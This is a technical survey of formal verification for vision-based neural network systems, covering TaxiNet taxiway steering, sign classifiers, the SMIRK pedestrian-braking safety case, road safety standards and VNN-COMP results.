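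## Steering an aircraft on the taxiway by camera: properties of the whole loop

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. It takes a 360-by-200-pixel colour image from a camera on the aircraft and estimates the cross-track error and the heading error. The cross-track error is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline in degrees. A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands.

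Each image has a correct answer, which is the aircraft's actual distance from the centreline. Engineers could partly write down how vibration relates to bearing wear, but nobody can write a rule that connects the 216,000 colour values in an image to that distance. The aircraft's required behaviour is much easier to write down, because it can be stated without mentioning images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses two requirements from Boeing: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction.

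### From the network to the loop

Both requirements apply to the closed loop of camera, network, controller and aircraft. The loop needs its own analysis because networks can satisfy most of their individual properties and still steer aircraft into collisions, as the ACAS Xu networks did.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe the taxiing loop in three equations. (The lead author, Sydney Katz, is not the Katz who led the Reluplex work.) If *p* is the true sideways position, θ the true heading error and φ the steering angle, each time step Δ*t* changes the state as follows:

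*p* ← *p* + *v*Δ*t* sin θ

θ ← θ + (*v*/*L*)Δ*t* tan φ

φ = −0.74*p̂* − 0.44θ̂

The hats mark the network's estimates. The speed *v* is 5 metres per second and the distance *L* between the front and back wheels is 5 metres, so a steering angle of 3 degrees turns the aircraft by about 3 degrees per second.

Under these equations, the controller has a chance to correct a single wrong estimate when the next image arrives, but a constant error keeps the aircraft off the line. If the network always adds *e* metres to the position, the aircraft stops turning only when −0.74(*p* + *e*) = 0, so it settles *e* metres to one side. A constant heading error of 10 degrees moves it about 6 metres to one side.

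Proving any property of this loop requires knowing which images the camera can produce at each position. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the range of real images mathematically.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network that produces runway images. They studied a Cessna 208B taxiing along a runway in a flight simulator, with edges 10 metres from the centreline. The network they wanted to verify was smaller than TaxiNet and took greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels. They proceeded as follows:

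1. They collected 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of the runway, at random positions up to 11 metres from the line and heading errors up to 30 degrees.
2. They trained a generative adversarial network. One part, the generator, produces images, while another part learns to tell them from the simulator's. Each improves against the other. The generator takes four inputs: *p*, θ and two latent variables, which account for differences between images from the same *p* and θ, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.
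3. They trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to copy the generator, because most verifiers could not process the original.
4. They connected the generator's output to the input of the taxiing network. The joined network goes from four numbers to a position and heading estimate, with the image as an intermediate layer.
5. They divided the possible values of *p* and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell and any latent values could produce.
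6. From those limits they calculated which cells the aircraft could enter next.

Suppose a cell covers positions from 4.00 to 4.17 metres and headings from 2.0 to 2.5 degrees, and the verifier finds that the steering angle lies between −5 and −3 degrees. After one second, the position lies between 4.17 and 4.39 metres and the heading between about −3.0 and −0.5 degrees. The analysis treats every cell that overlaps this rectangle as a possible next cell.

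Repeating this calculation is a form of reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system can reach from a given set of starting states. To check that the aircraft stays on the runway, Katz, Corso and colleagues worked backwards. They marked all cells beyond the runway's edges as failures, then marked every cell from which the aircraft might enter a marked cell, and repeated this step until it marked no new cells. The unmarked cells are safe starting points.

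The proof covers every position between the runway edges as long as the heading error is reasonably small. It is inconclusive for an aircraft that is near an edge and pointing away from the centre, probably because the aircraft has too little room to turn back. A forward analysis, starting from any position on the runway and any heading within 10 degrees of the centreline, showed that the set of reachable states shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and stays there.

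Rounding up to whole cells makes the analysis more pessimistic with each step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces this pessimism by analysing several steps together. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, a two-step analysis could prove that the aircraft was safe after 3 seconds, which the single-step methods could not.

### How large a loop the tools can handle

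Once a generator has replaced the camera, the problem resembles those in ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition whose neural-network category tests tools on closed loops, whereas VNN-COMP tests them on networks in isolation. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, including cruise control, a quadrotor and a robot avoiding an obstacle. Counting each variant of a benchmark separately, CORA proved or refuted 21 of the 23 cases it reported, CROWN-Reach 21 of 22 and JuliaReach 15 of 17. The fourth tool, immrax, reported six cases and assumed that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

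Some of the refutations were for simplified vertical collision-avoidance networks from the ACAS X family. CORA checked eight combinations of climb rate and pilot response and found near mid-air collisions in five.

No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. CORA proved that a controller can balance a pole on a moving cart, but only with the range of each starting value reduced to 40% of the original. That controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so the analysis has to pass through the network 500 times.

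The networks in these systems are all small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, and the inputs are quantities such as position and speed, not images. Even so, CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes to verify five seconds of quadrotor flight, although CORA took only 33 seconds. The training method can also speed up verification. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot controller trained in the ordinary way, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of inputs.

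### Whether the generator covers real images

The runway proof holds for every image the generator can produce. It applies to a real aircraft only if the generator can produce each image the camera records, or one that leads to the same steering.

Katz, Corso and colleagues tested this by computing the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could produce. They measured straight-line distance over all pixels, so changing one pixel from white to black counts as 1. The chosen generator came closer to the training images than an alternative that had failed to learn parts of the centreline dashes. The chosen generator's worst match showed the runway edge at a slightly wrong angle. The taxiing network also made similar errors on simulator images and generated ones, and simulated aircraft followed similar paths with both.

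This is reasonable evidence for the simulated stretch of runway, but little evidence for a different runway or different weather, because the test used the generator's own training images. A small pixel distance also does not ensure a similar estimate, as adversarial examples show. Engineers could rule out this problem by proving that the steering angle hardly changes within the measured distance of any generated image. Katz, Corso and colleagues left that combination of methods to future work.

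An assessor also cannot tell which conditions the proof covers, because the limits on the latent variables do not correspond to any amount of light or wear on the runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues initially let these variables range from −1 to 1, then narrowed the range to −0.8 to 0.8 because the generator often produced unrealistic images near the original limits. The change hardly affected the distance test.

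In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replaced such variables with physical quantities that have stated ranges. On runway images held out of training, their model had a root mean square error of 0.032, compared with 0.041 for the earlier generator of similar size. They did not repeat the taxiing proof.

Akinwande and colleagues improved the verification method and tested it on a car that must brake before reaching an obstacle. Using an existing generator of greyscale images, they divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They proved 6,536 safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464, whereas an earlier method had left 38% undecided. The analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. With colour images and their own model, they had settled just over 80% of the cells. They acknowledge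 that there is no formal guarantee that any of these models behaves like a real camera, and that they trained and tested their own only on simulated images.

### Stable but wrong estimates

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) reports failures that a generator could easily miss. Chakraborty and Bansal took images directly from the flight simulator at about a million combinations of position and heading, and ran a taxiing network on the full-size colour images. They then computed which starting states lead the aircraft off the runway. The result is approximate because it relies on sampled points, but they used it to find specific failures that they could replay.

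In one case, the morning image showed a painted marking near the side of the runway. The network estimated the aircraft's position as if the marking were the centreline, and the controller steered the aircraft off the runway. The aircraft taxied correctly when the researchers covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. From another starting point, the aircraft was safe in the morning but left the runway at night because the centreline was too dark.

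These failures do not contradict the proof by Katz, Corso and colleagues, who used a different network with much smaller images. But they show that what such a proof covers depends heavily on the images used to train the generator. If none of those images contains a side marking, the generator probably cannot produce one, and the proof will not cover images with side markings.

Proving pixel robustness might not have revealed the problem either, because robustness only requires nearby images to give nearly the same estimate, even if that estimate is based on the wrong line. A network that outputs "on the centreline, pointing straight" for every image would pass at any radius, but an aircraft steered by it that starts on the line with a heading error of 2 degrees would drift sideways at 17 centimetres per second and leave the runway in less than a minute.

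Comparing the estimate with the aircraft's true position would expose the error only if someone had collected an image at that spot. Chakraborty and Bansal needed 145 random simulations on average to encounter the marking failure once.

Pixel robustness still matters to the loop. Katz, Corso and colleagues cite earlier searches that found sequences of small image disturbances capable of steering the aircraft off the runway. They point out that these searches provide no guarantee and do not cover changes in lighting or skid marks.

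### Deriving the accuracy the loop needs

Another approach avoids modelling the camera. Engineers first work out which estimates the controller and aircraft can tolerate, then check whether the network's estimates are good enough. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, proposed dividing the proof in this way:

If the controller and aircraft are safe whenever assumption *A* holds, and the camera and network satisfy *A*, then the whole system is safe.

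Finding a suitable *A* was the difficult part. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives it automatically for TaxiNet. Its simplest model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (left, straight and right), so the network can give nine different estimates. "Centre" means within 2.7 metres of the line, and "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees. There are three commands: turn left, go straight and turn right. The algorithm assumes that any estimate could occur in any state, finds the sequences that break a safety limit, and works backwards to identify the estimates that must not occur.

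The table shows the resulting requirements. The percentages are calculated from these requirements and the error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured for TaxiNet on 11,108 images. Like their model, the calculation treats position and heading errors as independent.

| True position and heading | Unsafe commands | Acceptable estimates, out of 9 | Estimate exactly right | Estimate acceptable |
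|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | None | 9 | 64.9% | 100% |
| Centre, pointing left | Left | 6 | 92.1% | 99.8% |
| Centre, pointing right | Right | 6 | 49.6% | 89.6% |
| Left, straight | Left | 6 | 21.5% | 98.6% |
| Right, straight | Right | 6 | 40.6% | 87.9% |
| Left, pointing left | Left, straight | 3 | 30.5% | 97.1% |
| Right, pointing right | Right, straight | 3 | 31.1% | 74.3% |

The loop tolerates many wrong estimates. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, for example, an estimate of "centre, pointing right" is harmless because the controller still turns left. Requirements that specify which estimates are acceptable in each state give developers a more useful target than average accuracy. TaxiNet's estimates are unacceptable 26% of the time in this state but only 2.9% of the time in the mirror-image state, a difference that cannot be seen in its average errors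 of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain why the network performs better when the aircraft points left.

The 26% is not a prediction for a real aircraft. The model is so coarse that a single command can move the aircraft from the centre to the edge region, and an aircraft taxiing normally should seldom be in this state. A finer version with 303 possible estimates took 82 seconds to analyse. The network's size does not affect this time, because the derivation uses only the network's possible outputs.

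Engineers still have to show that the network meets the requirements. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof of this infeasible, so they propose monitoring the network's estimates during operation. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it has to stop the aircraft whenever a sequence of estimates could be unsafe. They confirmed that the aircraft in their model never breaks a limit with this monitor. However, the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft approaches 100% as the journey gets longer. This happens more slowly with a more accurate network.

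The measured error rates can also be used to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of these rates and analysed the resulting loop. They also tested a guard that rejects images when the network's internal activity matches patterns associated with large errors. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and on those the network chose the correct heading category 76% of the time, up from 70%. It also reduced the calculated probability of breaking either limit. But they could compute confidence intervals for only four time steps within the two hours allowed for the computation.

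The calculation assumes that the test images represent the conditions in service and that errors at different steps are independent. But errors can persist, because a misleading marking or a dark taxiway stays in view. Suppose a network is wrong in 20% of steps in the dark and never in daylight, and that half of all journeys take place in the dark. Averaging the two conditions gives an error rate of 10%, and so a 0.1% chance of being wrong in three consecutive steps. Treating them separately gives a chance of 0.8% in the dark and zero in daylight, or 0.4% across all journeys. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses this by dividing TaxiNet's test images into bright and dark sets and building a separate error model for each.

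Other researchers use the term "perception contract" for a specification of which estimates are acceptable in given conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) derived such contracts for a landing aircraft and a drone flying through gates, and identified a low sun as a condition that might make the system unsafe. Checking a contract still depends on data. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tests whether the real perception system satisfies its contract by comparing recorded inputs and outputs, because the system's dependence on the environment is too complex for a proof.

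## Recognising traffic signs and pedestrians: no definition in pixels

On the taxiway, engineers could measure the correct answer for every image and derive the accuracy they needed from a limit in metres. The correct output of a traffic-sign classifier is the label a person would give the picture, not a measurable quantity, and nobody can write down which pictures should be labelled "no overtaking". Pedestrian detectors have the same problem, since they must recognise people of every height, posture and style of dress.

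### Sign classifiers in the verification contest

*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* describes three sign classifiers that Postovan and Erașcu (2023) submitted to the annual contest between verifiers. They trained the networks on photographs of German road signs in 43 classes. The networks are binarised, meaning that most of their weights and neuron outputs can only be −1 or +1. This saves memory, which suits a small computer in a car. The largest network takes up 226 KiB, but would take up 6,932 KiB with ordinary 32-bit weights. This network classified 96.45% of the German test images correctly, but only 88.17% of Belgian signs and 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though the test covered only classes that those countries share with Germany.

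The benchmark tests local robustness. Each query takes one photograph and requires the network to keep the correct label when every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changes by up to ε. For an image of 30 by 30 pixels, the query lists limits for 2,700 colour values. If ε is 10, a value of 24 may range from 14 to 34. The query defines failure as any of the other 42 classes scoring at least as high as the correct one. The benchmark has 45 queries, covering three images for each network at ε values of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15.

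No tool proved any of them in 2023 or in 2026. In 2023, four of the seven tools gave answers. Each found between 7 and 39 counterexamples, but each also gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Tools gained 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each mistake, so Marabou won with 18 counterexamples and one mistake, while the tool with 39 counterexamples and three mistakes scored −60.

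Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the best tool found 36 counterexamples and no tool incurred a penalty. A counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at every larger radius for the same image, so 36 counterexamples mean that at least eight of the nine images can be misclassified after changes of no more than 15 levels.

Nine images are too few to estimate how often these networks fail. Binarisation may also make them unusually fragile, because a binarised neuron jumps from −1 to +1 when its sum crosses zero, whereas a ReLU changes gradually. Most verifiers compute their bounds by enclosing a neuron's response between straight lines, which is hard to do tightly around a jump.

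### Describing what a camera meets

A ball of radius 15 contains images that no camera would record, because every colour value can change independently. Most images in the ball show the original sign under faint speckle. The ball also leaves out many images that a camera will record. A white sticker on a black symbol can change a few values by as much as 255, low sun might brighten half the sign by 80 levels, and a camera a metre further to the left records a different outline. These images all lie outside the benchmark's largest radius, although a driver could still read the sign.

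Engineers can specify such changes by describing how they alter the image. If *T* is a transformation and θ stands for its settings, the requirement becomes:

for every θ in a stated range: class *f*(*T*(*x*, θ)) = class *f*(*x*)

In a simple model of glare, *T* adds the same amount, θ, to every colour value. For rotation, θ is an angle, and for a sticker it could be a position, a size and a colour. A reviewer can judge whether a sign might be tilted by 10 degrees much more easily than whether 10 levels of independent noise is a reasonable limit.

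*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) adapted randomised smoothing to this kind of requirement. The classifier takes a vote over randomly transformed copies of the image, rather than copies with noise added to the pixels, and the certificate covers a range of angles or shifts. Rotation is harder to certify than added noise because each rotation involves interpolating between pixels and rounding the result, so turning an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 does not give exactly the same picture as turning it by 15.

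Fischer and colleagues therefore had to bound the interpolation error, and the strength of the guarantee depends on how they did so. Their weakest version is heuristic, while the strongest gives a certificate for an individual image. In *GSmooth* (2022), certified accuracy is lower for pixelation and most kinds of blur than for rotation, because applying such a blur or pixelation twice is not even approximately the same as applying it once with a different setting.

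Rain and fog have no simple formula at all. Developers can instead train a generator to produce the change, much as the taxiway researchers trained one to replace the camera. A benchmark in the 2026 contest does this for slanted handwritten digits. Its generator *G* takes the original image *x* and a short code *z* for the slant, and the requirement is:

for every *z* within a set distance of a typical slant: class *f*(*G*(*x*, *z*)) = the correct digit

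The joined network has 792 inputs, but 784 of them are the fixed pixels of the original digit, so only eight numbers vary. Six tools settled all 72 queries, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to 8. As with the runway images, these proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so proofs using a generator trained on light rain would provide little evidence about heavy rain.

Smoothing can also use noise confined to realistic changes in an image. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) compares this kind of noise with ordinary pixel noise on a task that labels each pixel of a face as eye, lip and so on. At a noise level of 0.5, the confined version certified 84% of pixels as correctly labelled and the ordinary version 27%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two certificates cover different sets of altered images, and the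 method has not yet produced similar results on road scenes. At a noise level of 1.0, the ordinary version left fewer pixels unlabelled than at 0.5, but its predictions had settled on stable wrong labels, and its labelled regions hardly overlapped the true ones.

### Camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre

The proved range can be tiny when the change is physically realistic. MetaRoom, another benchmark in the contest, tests networks that recognise 20 kinds of indoor object for a robot. Its designers scanned rooms as dense clouds of points and can compute from these the picture a camera would take from any position. A typical query allows the camera to move by 0.00001 metres along one axis or turn by 0.00025 degrees. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 queries and found counterexamples to 6.

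A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves 0.00001 metres in less than a microsecond. A verifier would need 50,000 proofs to cover one metre of travel with intervals this narrow, and that is for one object seen from one direction.

The range is small partly because of how the benchmark encodes the camera's movement. The camera's position is one number, but the query replaces it with a lower and an upper limit for each of the image's 5,376 colour values. The verifier must consider every combination of values within those limits, including many pictures that no camera position would produce. At the edge of an object, a slight movement can switch a pixel from the object's colour to the background's, so the limits widen quickly. The wildfire study avoided this by keeping the fire's intensity as a single input and computing the image from it. Doing the same here would require a formula for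 the camera's view that verifiers can process.

The designers also chose these radii for a contest, and a success rate of 93% suggests that the tools could handle somewhat larger ones. The tools would have to improve by several orders of magnitude to cover the distance a car travels between two video frames.

### Two views of pixel robustness

Supporters of pixel robustness argue that it is the only exact requirement anyone can prove for a network of this kind, and that a narrow guarantee is better than none. They add that it needs no definition of a stop sign, and that at a small radius every violation is a real error.

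The opposing view is that this is the wrong property. It is easy to write down because it leaves out what makes signs hard to read, such as dirt, weather, distance and angle. Training for it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images in exchange for protection against speckle. A certificate might also reassure an assessor about conditions it does not cover.

The benchmarks suggest that verifiers can prove more than pixel robustness. They have proved nothing about the sign classifiers' pixel robustness, but they settled every query about slanted digits, a more realistic change. As in the wildfire study, the realistic change was easier to verify partly because far fewer quantities varied.

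The property is still useful as a test, because the 36 counterexamples are real errors that a test accuracy of 96% did not reveal. It is much weaker as a specification, because even 45 proofs would not show whether the network can read a sign with a sticker on it. The objection would matter much less if networks that resist speckle also resisted rain and changes of viewpoint, but neither the sign benchmark nor MetaRoom tests for that connection.

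### What the road standards ask for

The main standards for road vehicles do not rely on such proofs. ISO 26262, the established standard for functional safety, deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. A classifier can misread a sign without malfunctioning, because it may be running exactly as its developers built it.

ISO 21448 was written for this situation. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for the conditions it meets. Developers identify the conditions that could trigger a hazard and change the function if the risk is unreasonable. They then test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they judge the remaining risk small enough. The standard covers glare and dirt but excludes deliberate attacks, including the adversarial changes that first drew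 attention to robustness.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components and works alongside the other two. It does not require developers to specify the whole function. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which they should derive safety requirements, including a definition of the input space, safety analyses of the AI system and weaknesses discovered in operation. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), they may also need to adjust the requirements if the system cannot meet them. That is realistic for a trained network, but an assessor would have to check that a new safety argument supports each change and that developers are not simply lowering the target until the network passes.

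ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as an error rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this has not happened for Level 3 systems, which drive the car themselves but may need a person to take over. A developer can therefore follow the guidance and still not know whether a 93% detection rate is enough.

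Developers combine all this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The top claim might be that a car brakes for pedestrians on rural roads in daylight. Narrower claims support it, each based on a test report, an analysis or a review.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a trained model. It has six stages:

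1. Define which part of the system the argument covers and which safety requirements fall on the model.
2. Turn these into requirements on the model's performance and robustness.
3. Write requirements for the data, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Train the model and check it on the internal test data.
5. Verify it, by testing or formal proof, on data that had no influence on training.
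6. Install it in the full system and test that system in its operating conditions.

The stages together involve 34 documents, data sets and other artefacts. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that AMLAS focuses on development, so it helps less with keeping the argument valid once cars are on the road.

### A safety case for emergency braking

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS and a draft of ISO 21448 to a complete example and published everything, including the code. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. When its radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. SMIRK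 brakes only if the detection passes both this check and some simple plausibility rules.

The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 kilometres per hour and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line.

The top requirement is that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can fail in two ways, and Borg and colleagues traced each from hazard to test:

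| | Missed pedestrian | Braking for a "ghost" |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Probably fatal, but the driver can still brake | Possibly fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it |
| Requirement on the networks | Identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds | Reject false detections that do not resemble the training data |
| Example of a data requirement | Show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres | Include other objects that may appear on the road |
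| System test | 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians | 13 simulated encounters with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids |

This restores much of the traceability that a neural network lacks, but the links are to data instead of code. An assessor can trace a hazard to a set of images and then to a test result, but cannot trace it to any weight in the network, and still has no definition of a pedestrian.

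Numerical targets take the place of a definition in pixels. Engineers who had not helped develop the networks tested them on 208,884 new images. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true one was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered together.

| Measure | Target | Detector alone | With the familiarity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
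| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets all its requirements, but they use two different limits for the last one. The written requirement allows repeated misses in 1% of sequences, while in the results they apply a limit of 3%. The component had repeated misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it fails the requirement as written.

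The table also shows that, within 80 metres, the familiarity check reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Over all distances, 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses it caused involved male pedestrians. The only man in the verification data was a road worker, while the training data contained two men in ordinary clothes and a woman. The check apparently rejected some images of the worker as not showing a person. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it for the rest of the encounter.

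This makes the 7% limit on misses harder to interpret. If each image were an independent trial, a detector that missed 7% of pedestrians would miss the same person five times in a row less than twice in a million attempts. But under a rule that makes one rejection permanent, a single error can last until the collision. Borg and colleagues took the 93% target from an example in the AMLAS guidance, not from an analysis of acceptable risk, and then checked by experiment that it worked for SMIRK.

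### Robustness without a radius

SMIRK has four robustness requirements, and none contains a norm or a perturbation radius. The detector must perform as required in every situation within the operational design domain, and must identify pedestrians regardless of their upright pose, size and appearance. These are the changes that matter on a road, and nobody can express them as limits on pixels.

Borg and colleagues tested pedestrian detection by dividing the images into groups. They used children to test the effect of size, and the complete component detected 99.4% of them within 80 metres. It detected only 78% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture, but such images were rare, so this weakness hardly affects the overall averages. Despite the number of images, the evidence on appearance is limited, because the simulator offered only eight human figures and the final verification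 used three of them.

AMLAS allows formal proofs as evidence, but Borg and colleagues relied on testing, which they considered far more mature for networks like theirs. The 2026 contest includes a detection benchmark based on an earlier detector from the same family as theirs. It requires that at least one predicted box still identify the object with enough confidence after small pixel changes. The best tool proved 66 of 72 queries. The benchmark's network is a cut-down version that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, whereas SMIRK's camera produces images of 752 by 480.

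The final tests ran the whole system. The chosen positions, speeds, angles and figures could be combined into 2,430 encounters with pedestrians, from which Borg and colleagues selected 25 that together cover every pair of settings. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25, including four with the road worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. The network had detected the pedestrian, but there was no time to stop. SMIRK never braked for the geometric shapes.

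Borg and colleagues say that SMIRK must never run in a real vehicle. They have not systematically analysed how its safety case would carry over to one, but they expect the data and installation stages to change most. They excluded deliberate attacks, in line with ISO 21448. They also gave every geometric shape the same simple radar signature, which may have affected the system tests.

Their evidence on ghost braking has a further weakness. In a simulator, only scripted objects appear on the road, so the detector learned what is not a pedestrian almost entirely from empty scenery and cylinders. Borg and colleagues regard it as an open question how to specify such negative examples for simulated data. A real country road has deer, scarecrows, road signs and shadows, and a developer would have to decide which of them the data must include.

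## What verification tools can prove in 2026, and how far to trust them

SMIRK's developers preferred testing to formal proof. VNN-COMP, the annual contest between verifiers, is the best public measure of how far formal proof has come. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks in 2025. The 2026 contest had 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 queries.

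### How the contest works

Each query, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A correct verdict earns 10 points, running out of time earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150. This discourages guessing, but a tool that is right 95% of the time still gains 2 points per answer on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 150), and a certifier would need far more than 95% confidence.

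The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. Alpha-beta-CROWN, from a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won in both years. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. In the main track of 24 benchmarks in 2026, it scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points and settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, Ladner and colleagues report. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months using Claude Code, an AI system that writes software.

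### Larger networks, with limits

The table shows alpha-beta-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks. A ResNet is a deep image classifier with shortcuts that carry data past some of its layers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes how much each patch should influence the others.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Queries | Proved | Counterexamples | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
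| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 100% |
| ResNets, 100 image classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| ResNet, 200 image classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. In 2017, Reluplex took about ten days on a slightly smaller set and ran out of time on five queries. One of those five was property 7, which forbids strong turns when the aircraft have a large vertical separation. The network violates this property. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which the verifier nnenum found a counterexample in about two minutes.

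Verifiers can now handle networks with more than a few thousand neurons, the old rule-of-thumb limit. VGG-16 is the most striking example, but that result rests on 18 queries, some of which change only a single pixel. The ResNet results are stronger evidence because those benchmarks exclude images that a simple bound could already prove robust.

The transformers are much smaller than VGG-16 but harder to verify, because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation. Their queries allow each colour value to change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, but no other tool proved more than 123. The lower figure is safer because ACT incurred ten penalties on other benchmarks. The contest was also unlikely to expose a false proof here, because the designers had removed most images with adversarial examples.

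A network's size is generally a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In one design from *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026), the first part of the network maps every input in the ball to the same point, so the remaining layers can be any size without making the property harder to prove. Four of the five verifiers tested proved all five such queries, in less than six seconds on average, even though one network had 50 further layers.

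Another design has one hidden layer and places the ball at a chosen distance from a known point on the boundary between two classes. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all five queries whether the layer had 50 or 500 neurons. When the distance fell from 0.005 to 0.0001, it ran out of time on four of the five.

One benchmark draws on six networks trained for provable robustness. Its designer first tested them with alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 images each, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. The tool left 5% of the 60,000 queries undecided. For one network at a radius of 2/255, it proved 60.3% of images both correct and robust and left 14.3% undecided. For a narrower version, the figures were 66.0% and 6.6%. The wider network could therefore be the more robust of the two, but finding out would take more computing time.

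The tools still cannot verify some other networks. No tool has proved robustness for any of the binarised traffic-sign classifiers, and the contest includes no large language model. In its text benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools verify only the small two-layer classifier that takes those numbers as input.

### Mostly robustness

Twenty-three of the 30 benchmarks have published descriptions. The table sorts them by what their properties require.

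| What the property requires | Benchmarks | Queries | Settled by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness: the answer survives a change to the input | 11 | 2,227 | 2,021 (91%) |
| Functional: the output meets a condition taken from the task | 7 | 622 | 620 (99.7%) |
| Some of each | 2 | 182 | 182 (100%) |
| Artificial problems that test the verifiers | 3 | 192 | 191 (99%) |
| No published description | 7 | 395 | 395 (100%) |

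The functional group includes ACAS Xu, power-grid predictions that must respect the grid's physical limits, and controllers that must keep a system stable. Another benchmark joins the runway-steering network to its image generator and checks that the output stays close to a simpler linear model. Nine tools settled all 60 of its queries.

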